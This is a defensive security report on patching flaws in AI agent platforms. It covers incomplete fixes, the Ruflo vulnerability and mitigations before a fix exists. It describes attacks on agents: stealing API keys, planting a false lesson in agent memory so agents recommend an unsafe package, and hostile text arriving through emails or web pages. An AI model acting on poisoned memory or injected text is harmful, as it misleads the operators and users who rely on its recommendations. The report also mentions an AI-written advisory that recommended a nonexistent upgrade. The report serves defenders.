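Developers had proposed fixes for the three open flaws, but the maintainers had not accepted them, so the current release, 1.0.3, would still contain these flaws. However, the affected range in the flaws' records does not include 1.0.3. A developer who upgrades to it will probably see all five alerts disappear, although only two of the flaws have been fixed. A maintainer or CNA could correct this by extending the range in the other three records to include the current release.

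Developers also have to test their applications before releasing the upgrade, because version 1.0 changes the protocol and the order in which the client handles some data. CodeReport Global advises them to look for old copies of the client inside other packages and in the finished web application, because the build process copies the library's code into the files that visitors load. Updating the package list without rebuilding the application would leave the old code in use.

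A fix can also miss part of a flaw. According to GitLab's *GHSA-vcv2-r9jh-99m5* (2026), the maintainers of the agent tool agentic-flow fixed command injection in some of their code but overlooked the files for the server that agents call. Versions up to 2.0.13 remained open to the same kind of attack. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. At that rate, and if failures are independent, an operator who installs 20 security fixes has a 77% chance of getting at least one that is incomplete (1 − 0.93^20).

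### Ruflo: what a patch leaves behind

A complete fix prevents further attacks through a flaw, but it doesn't undo what an attacker has already done. Ruflo, formerly called Claude Flow, runs groups of agents for the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Its standard container setup accepted instructions from the network without a login. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026), an attacker could open a command shell in one of the containers, read the keys for paid AI services and alter what the agents had learned and stored.

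SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) reports that the security company Noma Security disclosed the flaw on 30 June 2026 and that Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours. The CVE record followed on 9 July. Operators who installed every release immediately were protected about a week before the others could learn from the public record why they should upgrade.

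Suppose an attacker got in on 29 June, copied the keys and added a false lesson to the agents' memory, such as a note that an unsafe package is the company's standard choice. The operator upgrades on 1 July. This closes the window of exposure for the flaw, and the scanner now shows a safe version. But the copied keys still work from any computer, and the agents keep recommending the unsafe package because the new version reads the same memory.

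SC Media's report advises operators to replace their keys, check the agents' memory for tampering and rebuild the containers from a clean image. If the operator creates new keys while the server is still open, an attacker can take those too. Rebuilding the containers removes programs the attacker installed there, but it leaves the agents' memory untouched if the operator stores it outside the containers so that it survives restarts.

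Checking the memory is the hardest step. A false lesson may look like a real one, and the operator may have no record of which agent wrote it. Restoring a copy from before the server went online, or deleting the memory, would be more reliable, but the agents would lose whatever they had learned since.

The upgrade may also be incomplete. Ruflo's fix made a locked-down configuration the default, but an operator who copied the old configuration file and changed only the image version might keep the open settings. It is therefore worth testing from another computer whether the server now refuses requests.

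All this is based on what the flaw made possible. CISA recorded no known exploitation in its 9 July assessment, and neither the CVE record nor SC Media identifies a victim. An operator has much less reason to discard months of memory if the server was never reachable from outside.

### What operators can do before a fix exists

The surest measure is to switch off the part that contains the flaw. Operators need a record that names the part to do this, and VulDB's CowAgent record listed it only as "an unknown function". The travel company could turn off Pelmet's calculator and lose only the arithmetic, but an operator whose whole product depends on the affected feature doesn't have that choice.

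Blocking access from the network works when an attacker has to connect to the software directly, as with Ruflo, CowAgent's console and the Langflow flaws. This conclusion rests mostly on logic, since a stranger can't send a request to a server they can't reach. Blocking access does nothing against hostile text that arrives as ordinary data. Pelmet's calculator receives its input from customers' emails, so a firewall that lets the emails through also lets the attack through. Nor would it stop attacks on the flaws ChainFuzzer found in which the hostile text came from web pages.

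Operators should check the advice in a record before following it. OpenCVE's page on the CowAgent flaw states that the vendor has provided no fix, but its summary recommends applying a patch. Below the summary is a longer list of actions written by an AI system. It starts with upgrading to a version that requires a login, then suggests disabling the service or restricting access to it. In April 2026, an operator who found no such version could use only the later suggestions.

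Limiting what an agent can do helps protect against flaws that nobody has announced. Attacks on unknown flaws have lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite. An operator can run the agent in a sandbox, under an account that can read only the files it needs, and give it keys with a low spending limit. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences and found the most support for established practices of secure design. Defences that rely on language models had the fewest measurements to support them.

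The tests of email agents support the same conclusion, since checks outside the model stopped far more attacks than a warning to the model did. However, Liu and colleagues escaped from several sandboxes.

If a fix is in the public source code, an operator can build the software from it without waiting for a release. Langflow's users could have done so from 10 March 2026, five weeks before version 1.9.0 came out. An operator who does this takes on the testing that the maintainers would normally do, and a scanner may keep raising alerts because the version number hasn't changed.

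Operators can also get warnings earlier by following a project's advisories and releases directly. A text search for "Upsonic" in new CVE records would have found VulDB's record on the first day, 19 days before GitHub's database named the package. Such a search works badly for a library with a common name like "agents", and someone has to read the results. The travel company depends on only a few AI tools, so reading them might take an engineer a few minutes a day.
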